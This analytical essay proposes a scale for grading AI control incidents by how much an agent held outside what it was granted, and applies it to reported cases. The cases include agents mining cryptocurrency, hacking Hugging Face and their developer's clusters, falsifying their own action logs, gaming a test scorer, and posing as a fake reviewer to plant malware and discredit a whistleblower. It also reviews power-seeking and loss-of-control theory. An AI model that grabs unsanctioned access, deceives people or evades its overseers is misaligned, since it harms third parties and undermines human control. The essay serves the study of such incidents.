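The size thresholds for money, compute, accounts and copies each describe one resource. A more useful way to compare whole incidents is by how close the system came to supporting itself, because this covers all four resources. The scale below grades incidents this way. It is an illustration made for this text, and no law, standard or AI developer uses it.

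- **Level 0**: the system held nothing outside what its operator had granted.
- **Level 1**: it held something, but not enough to keep running on.
- **Level 2**: it held enough to run a copy for a time without income.
- **Level 3**: its income covered its running costs.
- **Level 4**: its holdings grew faster than people removed them.

This scale differs from the size thresholds at the highest levels. The size thresholds put an administrator login at a big company at level 3 because of the damage it allows, but this scale puts it at level 2 at most, unless the system uses it to earn money or to spread faster than people can stop it. A flaw in this scale is that an agent that stole $100 million and earned nothing would stay at level 2, even though the money could keep one copy running for more than 5,000 years at $48 a day. None of the five incidents is known to involve that much money.

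Level 4 should apply only when somebody is trying to remove the system's holdings. Otherwise an agent that opened one email account on Monday and another on Tuesday, with nobody watching, would get the highest grade.

Each entry lists what the system acquired, how much, for how long, what harm followed, the level assigned, and the confidence in that grade. "Missing" means no figure was found, not that the figure is zero. Confidence is high if no missing figure could plausibly change the level, medium if one could but the other evidence consistently supports one level, and low if the level is not much better than a guess.

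### ROME's diverted processors

ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-linked lab, used its training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Its developers, the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describe this in their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). The report is mostly about how they trained the agent and covers the diverted processors in one sentence.

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, which was the team's first sign of a problem. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some looked like attempts to reach other parts of the internal network. The team suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity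 itself, though none of its tasks included or required mining.

So nobody instructed the agent to mine, and the mining was outside what it had been granted. The developers don't report how many processors it used, for how long, how much it earned, or who owned any wallet that received the earnings. Their system can run tens of thousands of separate test environments at once, so the number of processors could be tiny or very large. They mention compute diverted from training, higher operating costs, and legal and reputational exposure, but give no sums.

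ROME is at level 1 if it diverted any processors. It would be at level 2 if it diverted enough of them, for long enough, to run a copy of a capable model. The whole training cluster could have run one, but nobody has said how much of the cluster ROME diverted.

Mining produces income, but level 3 should require enough income to cover the system's running costs if it had to pay them. Without an earnings figure, there is no case for grading ROME at level 3. Its developers were paying those costs, as the victim does when an agent uses a stolen key, and they could stop the mining by ending the training run.

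In what the developers call the most striking instance, the agent opened a remote-access channel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. They also don't say who controlled the machine at that address, which could matter more than the mining. If the agent did, it had a machine that Alibaba couldn't switch off, but if the machine was a public service or belonged to a stranger, the channel may have been of very little use. ROME gets level 1 with low confidence.

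### What OpenAI's agents held at Hugging Face

The records of the Hugging Face attack are much better. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing how well its models could hack, using tens of thousands of agents. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for that report. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

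Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had a problem that was impossible to solve. They were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its report on the attack, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents' motive doesn't lower the grade, which covers only what they held.

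OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what they held:

- They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and had full control of at least one.
- They had administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and started a workload of their own in another.
- They had credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud services, internal network and messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.
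- They controlled a customer's program hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and used the account of someone at another, unnamed firm to store files.

The first known command ran on a Hugging Face machine on the afternoon of 11 July, and the intrusion ended on 13 July, so the agents held these machines for a little over two days at most. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

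It is less clear whether the agents could have run a copy of a model on the machines they held. The 41 machines processed datasets, and OpenAI doesn't say what hardware they had. The agents left a small script on them that kept checking for new instructions and sent back results. The models themselves stayed on OpenAI's hardware, so as far as anyone has reported, no copies ran at Hugging Face.

Level 2 requires only that the agents held enough resources to run a copy, not that they ran one. They could start new workloads in somebody else's cluster, and they had credentials for several cloud environments. At least some of this access was very likely enough to run one agent for a while. If all of those credentials turned out to be too limited to start a suitable machine or pay for calls to a model, the Hugging Face part of the incident would drop to level 1.

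The harm was mostly loss of private information. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account and some rows of private datasets. They also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it. No figure is available for what the incident cost Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of free model credits on its investigation, which gives some idea of the cost of just finding out what had happened.

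### Whether 700 agents on OpenAI's hardware count as copies

The number of running copies that the agents held could be zero, 700 or 1,200, depending on how the grader reads the grant.

The case for zero is that OpenAI started all of these agents itself, on its own machines, for a test it wanted to run. On that reading, they are no different from the agents it put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

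The case for 700 uses the same reasoning that was applied to ROME's mining. OpenAI granted its computing power for solving test problems, not for attacking another company. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and reasoned their way into joining it anyway. From then on, each copy that joined was using OpenAI's hardware for something OpenAI hadn't approved.

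Counting all 1,200 seems excessive, though a strict grader could go that far because OpenAI hadn't approved the messaging either. Some agents used the message board to work together on the intended solutions to their problems, which broke the rules of the test, but they were still doing the test.

The best argument against counting any of them is that the agents didn't control whether they kept running. Early on 12 July, many of their runs ended, and the attack wound down afterwards. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. Agents that had their own hardware could have kept running.

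The fairest record is probably "about 700 diverted copies, none outside the operator's control". The 700 were partly coordinated but had no single controller. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.

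Whether the grader includes the copies greatly affects the count but not the level, because the access at Hugging Face already supports level 2. If the agents had never got beyond the message board, the incident would be at level 0 without the copies, or level 1 if the grader counted the board as something held. Including the copies would raise it to level 2, since 700 running copies evidently have enough to run on. A grader who included them but used the size thresholds would reach level 1, because OpenAI could stop all 700 in one action by cancelling the test.

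METR's data lacked a small part of the agents' communication, and there was so much of the rest that METR relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The agents under study had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR checked contained some falsified steps, all on a small scale. The count of 700 is therefore inexact, but these problems are unlikely to have made it ten times too high.

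### The takeover inside OpenAI

Stuart Russell said that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers only to "parts of" its internal research infrastructure. The technical report gives several figures, but not the number of machines in the cluster that the agents took over, so Russell's claim is hard to confirm or reject.

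The agents first gained administrator rights over an internal software store on 26 June, nearly two weeks before the tests that METR investigated. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to the hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop the tests. The agents kept their administrator rights for about nine days, until OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July after an outage that the agents' activity had caused.

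The larger takeover came on 19 July. By then a different internal model was taking the test, and its agents found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. They gained full control of a machine and then of the cluster it belonged to, and used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security tools. OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six workloads the agents had created and removed 22 administrator accounts.

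Those are the numbers responders found, and the peak may have been higher. OpenAI's timeline records that some of the agents' workloads were deleted at 17:11, about half an hour before staff began stopping the tests. It doesn't identify who or what deleted them. The 22 accounts may not all have existed at once, because agents had been creating such accounts since June.

OpenAI states that this activity didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigation didn't cover it, so the figures for OpenAI's own systems come from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster, a database and its storage systems, but doesn't report what this cost. It reports no effect on customer data or products.

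An agent that can start workloads in its developer's cluster has enough resources to run for a time, so this part of the incident also gets level 2. None of the agents is known to have earned anything, which rules out level 3. That leaves level 4 to consider. For two days in July, the agents' holdings at Hugging Face grew very fast, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI tried once to remove the agents' access before the Hugging Face attack. After taking the software store offline, it revoked their credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. About 47 hours later, agents had found another way to reach the internet. This seems to fall short of level 4 despite how quickly they replaced their access, because OpenAI had restarted the tests itself on 7 July and the agents didn't regain administrator rights until 13 July.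 When staff made a serious effort to remove everything on 20 July, they got most of it within hours. OpenAI thought it had shut down every workload using that family of models by 23 July, but it found and shut down one more on 29 July.

On this evidence, once people understood what they were dealing with, they could remove the agents' holdings faster than the agents could add to them. The incident as a whole gets level 2 with medium confidence. The size thresholds would put it at level 3 at least, because the agents controlled one organisation's infrastructure, and arguably at level 4, because many organisations depend on Hugging Face. Those thresholds measure how much the agents could have broken, which was a lot. The grade is lower because the agents were poorly placed to keep going without OpenAI's hardware.

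### Anthropic's models in three organisations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were looking for a piece of hidden information and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection. They did have a connection, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

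| Model | What it obtained | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | one organisation's credentials, and a database with several hundred rows of real data | carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | an email account, an account for publishing software, code running on 15 systems, and a security company's credentials | decided it was still in a simulation |
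| An internal research model, in one run | access to one company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | stopped |

Adding these holdings together would be misleading. The three models ran separately, and Anthropic doesn't report that they shared anything, so no system ever held all of them. Each organisation should therefore get its own grade, and the incident takes the highest of the three. It makes sense to grade OpenAI's agents as a group because they passed credentials to each other on a message board.

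The 9,000 scanned targets were at most within reach, so they don't count. The 15 real systems that downloaded and ran Mythos 5's malicious software package are harder to classify. The package was online for about an hour. One of the systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to Mythos 5, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

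The security company's system clearly counts as held, because Mythos 5 got something from it and used it. Whether the other 14 count depends on what running the package allowed. An agent directs a machine only if it can give the machine new instructions. Mythos 5 wrote the code, so in one sense it decided what those machines did, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it could send them new instructions. There is no such doubt about the 41 machines at Hugging Face, because the script on each one kept requesting more instructions.

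The count for Mythos 5 is therefore at least one system and at most 15. Either figure gives level 1 unless one of the machines could run a capable model, or the security company's credentials allowed Mythos 5 to start new machines. Neither the hardware nor the extent of those credentials is reported. Mythos 5 had no money. It needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get the money for a number, but each failed. It eventually found an email provider that didn't require one.

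A bigger dispute is whether anyone instructed the models to do this. Anthropic had told them to break into a system and retrieve something, and hadn't limited where they could look. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If the instruction covered whatever the models could reach, the acquisitions were instructed and the level is 0 for all three organisations.

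That reading stretches the instruction too far. Anthropic asked the models to attack a fictional target, and no sensible operator would have agreed to attacks on real companies. The reading is also hard to apply to Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and kept going. The case for level 0 is strongest for the internal research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. But it had already gained access by then, so level 1 seems right for all three, though some are less to blame than others.

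The duration is mostly unreported. The package was online for about an hour, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the stolen credentials worked. The earliest case dates from April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The harm consists of exposed data and stolen credentials, and its cost is unreported. The grade is level 1 with medium confidence.

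### The invented identities in AISI's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, although the internet connection was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see what the models could do. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

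Some of those 19 actions didn't gain the agent any resources. When an agent researches a programmer, sends an email full of lies, or hides malicious instructions where other AI systems might read them, it may be preparing to acquire something, but it doesn't hold anything new afterwards.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. Willison (2026), quoting AISI's technical paper, reports that the agent opened one GitHub account to submit the code and a second to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong with it. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer that the code was malware, the agent used its second account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*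 (2026). The maintainer didn't accept the code.

A grader should count accounts rather than invented people, because one email account can send messages under any number of names, and the agent can't do anything with a name that has no account. The count for this run is two GitHub accounts, plus whatever the agent used to send email. The total for all 10 runs is missing. As far as is known, these accounts could only post and send messages, which puts them in the lowest rank.

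The agent also briefly gained access to a computer. Someone who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment to see what it would do, and the agent had access to that environment while the code ran. The exact duration is not given. The person had taken precautions, and AISI found no resulting harm.

How long the agents held the accounts depends on whether the grader counts only the run that created them or also their later use. The timeline of the most serious run covers 34.5 hours. But one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did. Similarly, inside OpenAI, the agents of 19 July used a key that others had stolen days earlier. In both cases, agents could use the account or key until someone removed it, so the recorded period should end at removal. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert, and GitHub helped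 remove what the agents had left behind, but the removal date is missing.

The main dispute is about what the grant allowed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the prompt that AISI published and concluded that the models broke no rules and only found loopholes. AISI concedes that it didn't tell the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their use of the internet. If permission to use the internet includes permission to open accounts, the GitHub accounts were within the grant.

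Permission to use the internet probably covers opening an ordinary account to download a tool, but it is much harder to believe that it covers opening a second account to deceive a maintainer. The US agencies' definition of a control incident includes implicit limits, and this seems to be one. Even a grader who fully accepts Schneier's reading can't assign level 0, because AISI had no power to grant access to a stranger's computer, and the agent had that access, if only briefly. The incident is at level 1 either way, with high confidence.

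AISI reports no real-world harm. It adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and the outcome depended on people being alert.

### The Medicare portal and the reading of files

The remaining case involves an OpenAI agent in the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It can't be graded because nearly everything on the form is missing, including how the agent got in, what it opened, how long it had access and what harm followed. The grade would also depend largely on whether reading files counts as acquiring a resource.

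Under the definition used here, reading private data usually doesn't count as acquiring resources. A medical record doesn't give an agent money, a processor, a login or a copy of itself. An agent that read a million records would have caused a serious breach of privacy but would be no better able to keep running.

An agent that reads a file containing a working secret has acquired an account. This applies to any of the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read, if they still worked, and to the credentials that Opus 4.7 extracted, but not to the several hundred rows in the database. A file of model weights is an intermediate case, because an agent that has one and can rent suitable hardware has most of what it needs to reach level 2.

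The level can also depend more on how an agent gets to the files than on the files themselves. If an authorised user had sent the agent to look up that user's own records, everything would be inside the grant, and the level would be 0. It would also be 0 if the portal had shown the files to anyone without a login. But if the agent had used a login that nobody gave it, the login would be an account held outside sanctioned use, and the incident would be at level 1 for as long as the login worked.

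Some graders would count data as a fifth resource, since an agent could sell it or use it for blackmail. That would move the Medicare incident to level 1 if the agent read private files by any route it hadn't been granted. It wouldn't change the other four grades, because each of those systems also held a machine, an account or diverted compute.

Counting stolen data as a resource is a problem because nobody can take the data back. A company can cancel a login or switch off a server, but it can't delete a copy of a medical record that an agent has sent elsewhere. The grader would have to mark the data as still held long after everything else was gone, even if the agent no longer existed. It is simpler to record stolen data as harm and count it as a resource only when it gives access to something else.

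### The five grades beside the harm

The table shows each grade next to the harm that the companies and investigators have reported. The level column also shows how the grade would change if a missing figure or a disputed point turned out differently.

| Incident | What the system held | How long | Resource level | Confidence | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, reported December 2025 | diverted training processors, number missing | missing | 1, or 2 if the share was enough to run a copy | low | lost compute, higher costs and legal exposure, sums missing |
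| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, June and July 2026 | 41 machines at Hugging Face, administrator rights at OpenAI, about 700 diverted copies | just over two days at most at Hugging Face, about nine days at OpenAI and again in mid-July | 2, or 1 if the access couldn't support a copy and the diverted copies don't count | medium | private code and data copied, an outage and a rebuild at OpenAI, cost missing |
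| Anthropic's models in three organisations, disclosed July 2026 | credentials, access to a database and an application, between 1 and 15 systems that ran a package | about an hour for the package, otherwise missing | 1, or 0 if the test instructions covered real targets | medium | several hundred rows of data exposed, credentials stolen, cost missing |
| AISI's tests, July 2026 | two GitHub accounts in the worst run, brief access to one computer, total number of accounts missing | 34.5 hours for the worst run, date of final removal missing | 1 | high | none found |
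| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | missing | missing | not graded; 0 or 1 if it only read files | none | missing |

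## Whether resources held predict harm

Among the incidents graded so far, the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face has the highest level and also did the most reported damage. That supports resource grading, but it is a single case. The PocketOS agent acquired no resources, so it would have been at level 0 even as it deleted a company's database. With so few graded incidents, the belief that systems holding more resources will go on to do worse harm is based mostly on theory.

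### Why resources should matter

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea now called instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that some things are useful for a very wide range of goals. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's ultimate goals can therefore still predict some of what it will try to get. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to own all the world's tungsten would both find money and computing power useful.

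If resources help with nearly any goal, a system with more of them can do more of whatever it is trying to do, which may include more harm. Grading incidents by resources would therefore suit graders, who seldom know the system's goal.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state gives it some reward. A reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state, stands for the agent's goal. The power of a state is how well an agent starting there could do on average, across many possible reward functions:

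POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- **s** is the state the agent is in.
- **γ** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values later rewards. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.
- **V\*(s, γ)** is the most reward the agent could collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly.
- **R(s)** is the reward for being in s at the start. The formula subtracts it because the agent can't change where it already is.
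- **E** is the average over possible reward functions, weighted by how likely each one is.

The fraction at the front turns a total over time into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n states to choose from, an agent's power is n/(n + 1).

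Turner and colleagues prove that, for "most" reward functions, states with more options have more power and keeping options open tends to be optimal. They use "most" in an unusual sense, to mean that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the reward of 3 is in one of the rooms, so staying on is the best choice. Shutdown usually leads to a single state with no way out, so optimal agents in this model tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

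### From power to harm

The theorems concern which policies tend to be optimal, whereas a resource grade depends on how much harm to expect from a given holding. Their formula for power averages what the agent could gain and leaves out what anyone else would lose. Under this formula, an agent with $1 million has the same power whether it wants to cure a disease or empty other people's bank accounts.

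To estimate expected harm from an agent's power, a grader would need to know which goals real agents have and how much pursuing each goal would harm other people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. They also note that AI designers usually try to specify good rewards, so real agents' goals aren't chosen at random.

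In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

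He also objects to counting options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a huge network of states, called Dreamland, where an agent can move around freely but can never leave or do anything except harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than everywhere else, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, designers can remove the threat by telling them about Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would notice that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of options was never a good guide to behaviour. Graders face a similar problem with accounts, since a hundred nearly identical email accounts offer more "options" than one bank login.

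Thorstad mainly argues against predictions that agents will seek power. That argument matters less when grading an incident in which the agent has already acquired resources. The grader still has to predict what the agent will do with them, and the theorems help little with that.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. Using a more general model than Turner and colleagues, he concludes that there is "an element of truth" in the claim that agents have reason to pursue power. But he also proves that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing something about its final goals. For example, $1 million in a wallet is more useful than administrator access to a hospital's network to an agent that wants to rent servers, but less useful to one that wants patient records. A scale from 0 to 4 ranks all such holdings regardless of the agent's goals. This may be a reasonable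 convenience, but whoever writes the scale has to defend the order on other grounds.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the theory is least useful for systems that hold few resources, and the systems in every recorded incident held few compared with near-absolute power.

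Even in the simple model, gaining more power isn't always optimal for an agent. Turner and colleagues describe a choice between moving to a state with a power of 3/4 and moving to one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move to the more powerful state is optimal only a third of the time. They call this kind of power-seeking a detour, because the extra options don't help an agent that can get its reward more directly.

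The formula also assumes that the agent acts perfectly, which exaggerates what a clumsy agent could do. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would let any reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore offer a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best one that exists.

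In one example, an agent could in principle reach five end states, but two of them require finding one exact action among an astronomical number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it learns how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five, even though its position hasn't changed. Similarly, a stolen administrator login is of little use to an agent that can't work out what to do with it, but the same login could become much more dangerous after a model upgrade.

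*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, considers a wider range of agents, including ones that learn from their environment and ones that act at random. That makes the theory more relevant to real AI systems, but it still describes only what agents tend to choose.

### A precondition that needs a trigger

Apollo Research, which studies deception and loss of control in AI systems, treats resources as one ingredient among several. In the full text of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) describe a "state of vulnerability". An AI system creates this state when it has enough of four things to cause loss of control, or could get enough of them by itself:

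- **Resources**, which they don't define separately.
- **Affordances**: the opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world, such as an internet connection or a way to send email.
- **Permissions**: what its operator authorises it to do with those opportunities.
- **Capabilities**: what it can do under ideal conditions.

Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. An agent that can open a social-media site but may only read it has the affordance without the permission to post. An agent with permission to post but no connection to the site lacks the affordance.

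The state of vulnerability doesn't cause harm until something sets it off, which Stix and colleagues call a catalyst. The catalyst can be misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or a "pure malfunction", where the system breaks in a way that nobody foresaw. In one such malfunction, some older GPT models, when asked what a rare string of letters referred to, explained the word "distribute" instead.

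A system may also accumulate resources for some time before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues call this "suspended" loss of control. The hypothetical agent that rents servers and runs copies of itself roughly fits this description.

If loss of control requires four ingredients and a trigger, a count of resources measures only one of the ingredients and ignores the trigger. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents have enough of each ingredient, that a trigger occurs for one agent in ten, and that all of these are independent. Then one agent in 160 causes loss of control, compared with one in 80 among agents with enough resources. Knowing that an agent has enough resources doubles its estimated risk, but 79 out of 80 such agents still cause no loss of control.

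In practice, the ingredients of harm aren't independent, which makes the resource count a better predictor. An agent that has acquired $1 million without permission has shown that it is capable and that its operator's limits didn't hold. It has probably also shown some misalignment, so the trigger may already be present. Unsanctioned holdings could therefore be informative mainly as evidence of the other ingredients.

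A low count of resources held is less reassuring than it seems, because a system that could acquire resources by itself qualifies just as much as one that already has them. An agent with no resources may acquire many within hours, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

People can also create a state of vulnerability by giving a capable system broad access to something important. Stix and colleagues expect competitive pressure to push companies to do this. This access would be authorized, so the resource grade would stay at 0 until the system did something nobody had asked for.

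Stix and colleagues describe their account of what follows a state of vulnerability as speculative and give no probabilities. They expect most paths from that state to end in loss of control eventually, but this could be true even if the risk in any one year were small. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to 63 per cent over a century. Their forecast therefore doesn't help a grader with ten open incidents this week decide which one to worry about. Their four ingredients are a good guide to what an incident report should record, but no one has yet shown that any of them predicts harm.

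### Small holdings, sanctioned access and agents that want to pass tests

Deleting data, sabotaging a system and manipulating people require hardly any resources. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 needed only two GitHub accounts and some email to try to plant malicious code in an open-source project. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the harm could have spread to everyone who installed the software. The agent would have gained no resources until the code ran somewhere.

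A defender of the resource grade can reply that a predictor can be useful without catching every case, just as smoking predicts lung cancer even though some people who have never smoked get it. On this view, the grade is useful if agents with large holdings do more harm on average. This is fair as long as agents with no holdings cause only a modest share of the total harm. But they may well cause most of it, because many agents already have permission to delete things, while very few have ever taken over a server.

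The most dangerous resources may be ones that an operator granted. An agent that makes payments for a bank could do more damage with its ordinary access than another agent could do with $100,000 of stolen money. Counting granted resources would capture this risk, but it would also give a high grade to every big deployment, such as OpenAI's 10,000 agents working on a mathematics problem, before anything had gone wrong.

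A compromise is to list an agent's sanctioned access separately after it has had a control incident, because the operator then has less reason to trust the agent. In the Hugging Face case, that list would start with the OpenAI hardware the agents were running on.

The agents of 2026 mostly seem to have been trying to pass tests. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their scorer worked, and Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a free AI model because its account had run out of credits. An agent like this has no use for a server once its task is over, so the resources it holds seem unlikely to be the start of a plan to accumulate more.

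The Hugging Face attack also shows that an agent can do real damage without any such plan, since the agents copied private code and data. Resources can also outlast the agent that acquired them, as with the key material that earlier agents left inside OpenAI. Motive probably affects how long an agent tries to keep its resources more than how much it takes. If companies start giving agents tasks that last for months, an agent trying only to finish its task might try to keep a server for that long.

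### What worms and botnets show

Nobody has measured a large population of rogue AI agents. The nearest things with measured sizes are computer worms and the networks of hijacked machines, called botnets, that take orders from a controller. Four well-known outbreaks give an idea of how size and damage relate:

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Estimated loss | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from 2008 | several million at its peak | disputed, up to about $9 billion | very little after spreading |
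| Mirai, 2016 | about 600,000 at its peak | no agreed total | flooded internet services with traffic |
| WannaCry, 2017 | more than 200,000 | hundreds of millions to about $4 billion | encrypted files and demanded ransom |
| NotPetya, 2017 | tens of thousands at least | about $10 billion | destroyed data |

The Mirai count is the best documented of these figures. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis and colleagues, 2017) tracked the botnet for seven months. Europol gave the WannaCry figure of more than 200,000 within days of the outbreak. The NotPetya count is poor. Microsoft's early figure was under 20,000 machines, but the shipping company Maersk later said it alone had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The $10 billion loss figure is a White House estimate. All the loss figures are rough, and the one for Conficker was more an extrapolation than a count.

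The smallest outbreak caused the greatest losses, and Conficker, the largest, did the least with the machines it infected. Mirai probably cost less than WannaCry. If so, the rank correlation between machines and losses is between −0.4 and −1 (where −1 means the order by size is the exact reverse of the order by losses), depending on how much Conficker cost.

Four cases are too few to show that smaller outbreaks do more damage, and these four are famous because they were either very big or very costly. Leaving out the thousands of worms that were neither makes larger outbreaks look less damaging, even if size and damage are unrelated.

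The comparison shows that other factors can matter much more than the number of machines infected. NotPetya was designed to destroy data, and it got inside company networks because it spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Even if it infected 100,000 machines, the loss comes to $100,000 per machine. For WannaCry, the highest loss estimate works out to at most $20,000 per machine.

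Some kinds of harm do grow with the number of machines controlled. The Mirai botnet knocked out websites by sending them more traffic than they could handle, and twice as many hijacked cameras can send roughly twice as much traffic. Password guessing and spam scale in the same way. A resource count is likely to predict these kinds of harm best, and to do worst when a single login to the right system is enough to cause the harm.

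Conficker also shows the difference between infecting a machine and controlling it. Defenders took over the internet addresses that the worm used to fetch instructions, and the attackers eventually abandoned it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover. Counting infected machines would have ranked Conficker among the biggest threats in the world, but the attackers could still direct almost none of them, so the number they could direct was the better guide to the danger.

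Worms are an imperfect guide to AI agents. Every copy of a worm runs much the same code, and a person decided in advance what it would do. An AI agent can read what it finds, notice that one machine belongs to a hospital and change its plan, so a given number of machines could be more dangerous under an agent's control than under a worm's. But a worm can run on a cheap camera, while a capable model needs at least one good accelerator or a provider willing to host it, so populations of AI agents may be smaller and easier to cut off. The people behind most worms also wanted money or destruction, which isn't the aim of an agent trying to get a good score.

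### How to test the grade properly

A convincing test has to fix the prediction before anyone knows the outcome. It could work like this:

1. Within 72 hours of detecting an incident, a grader assigns a resource level using only what is known by then, and locks it.
2. Another grader, who hasn't seen that level, ranks the same incidents by permissions alone, meaning what each agent's operator had allowed it to do before the incident.
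3. Six months later, someone who has seen neither prediction estimates the harm done since the grading, including money lost, services interrupted, data exposed and staff time spent on repairs.
4. The researchers calculate how well each prediction matches the order of the incidents by harm.

The last step uses a rank correlation to measure how well the predictions match the harm. For n incidents with no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an incident's rank by prediction and its rank by harm. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Ranks are suitable because the gap between levels 1 and 2 isn't the same size as the gap between levels 2 and 3. They also keep one $10 billion disaster from dominating the result. With only five levels there will be many ties, so the researchers would need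 a version of the formula that allows for them, or they could use the underlying counts to order incidents within a level.

The harm estimate has to be limited to harm that occurs after the grading. If an agent steals $5 million, the theft raises its grade and is also a $5 million loss. That loss shouldn't count as a successful prediction, because the grade already reflects the theft.

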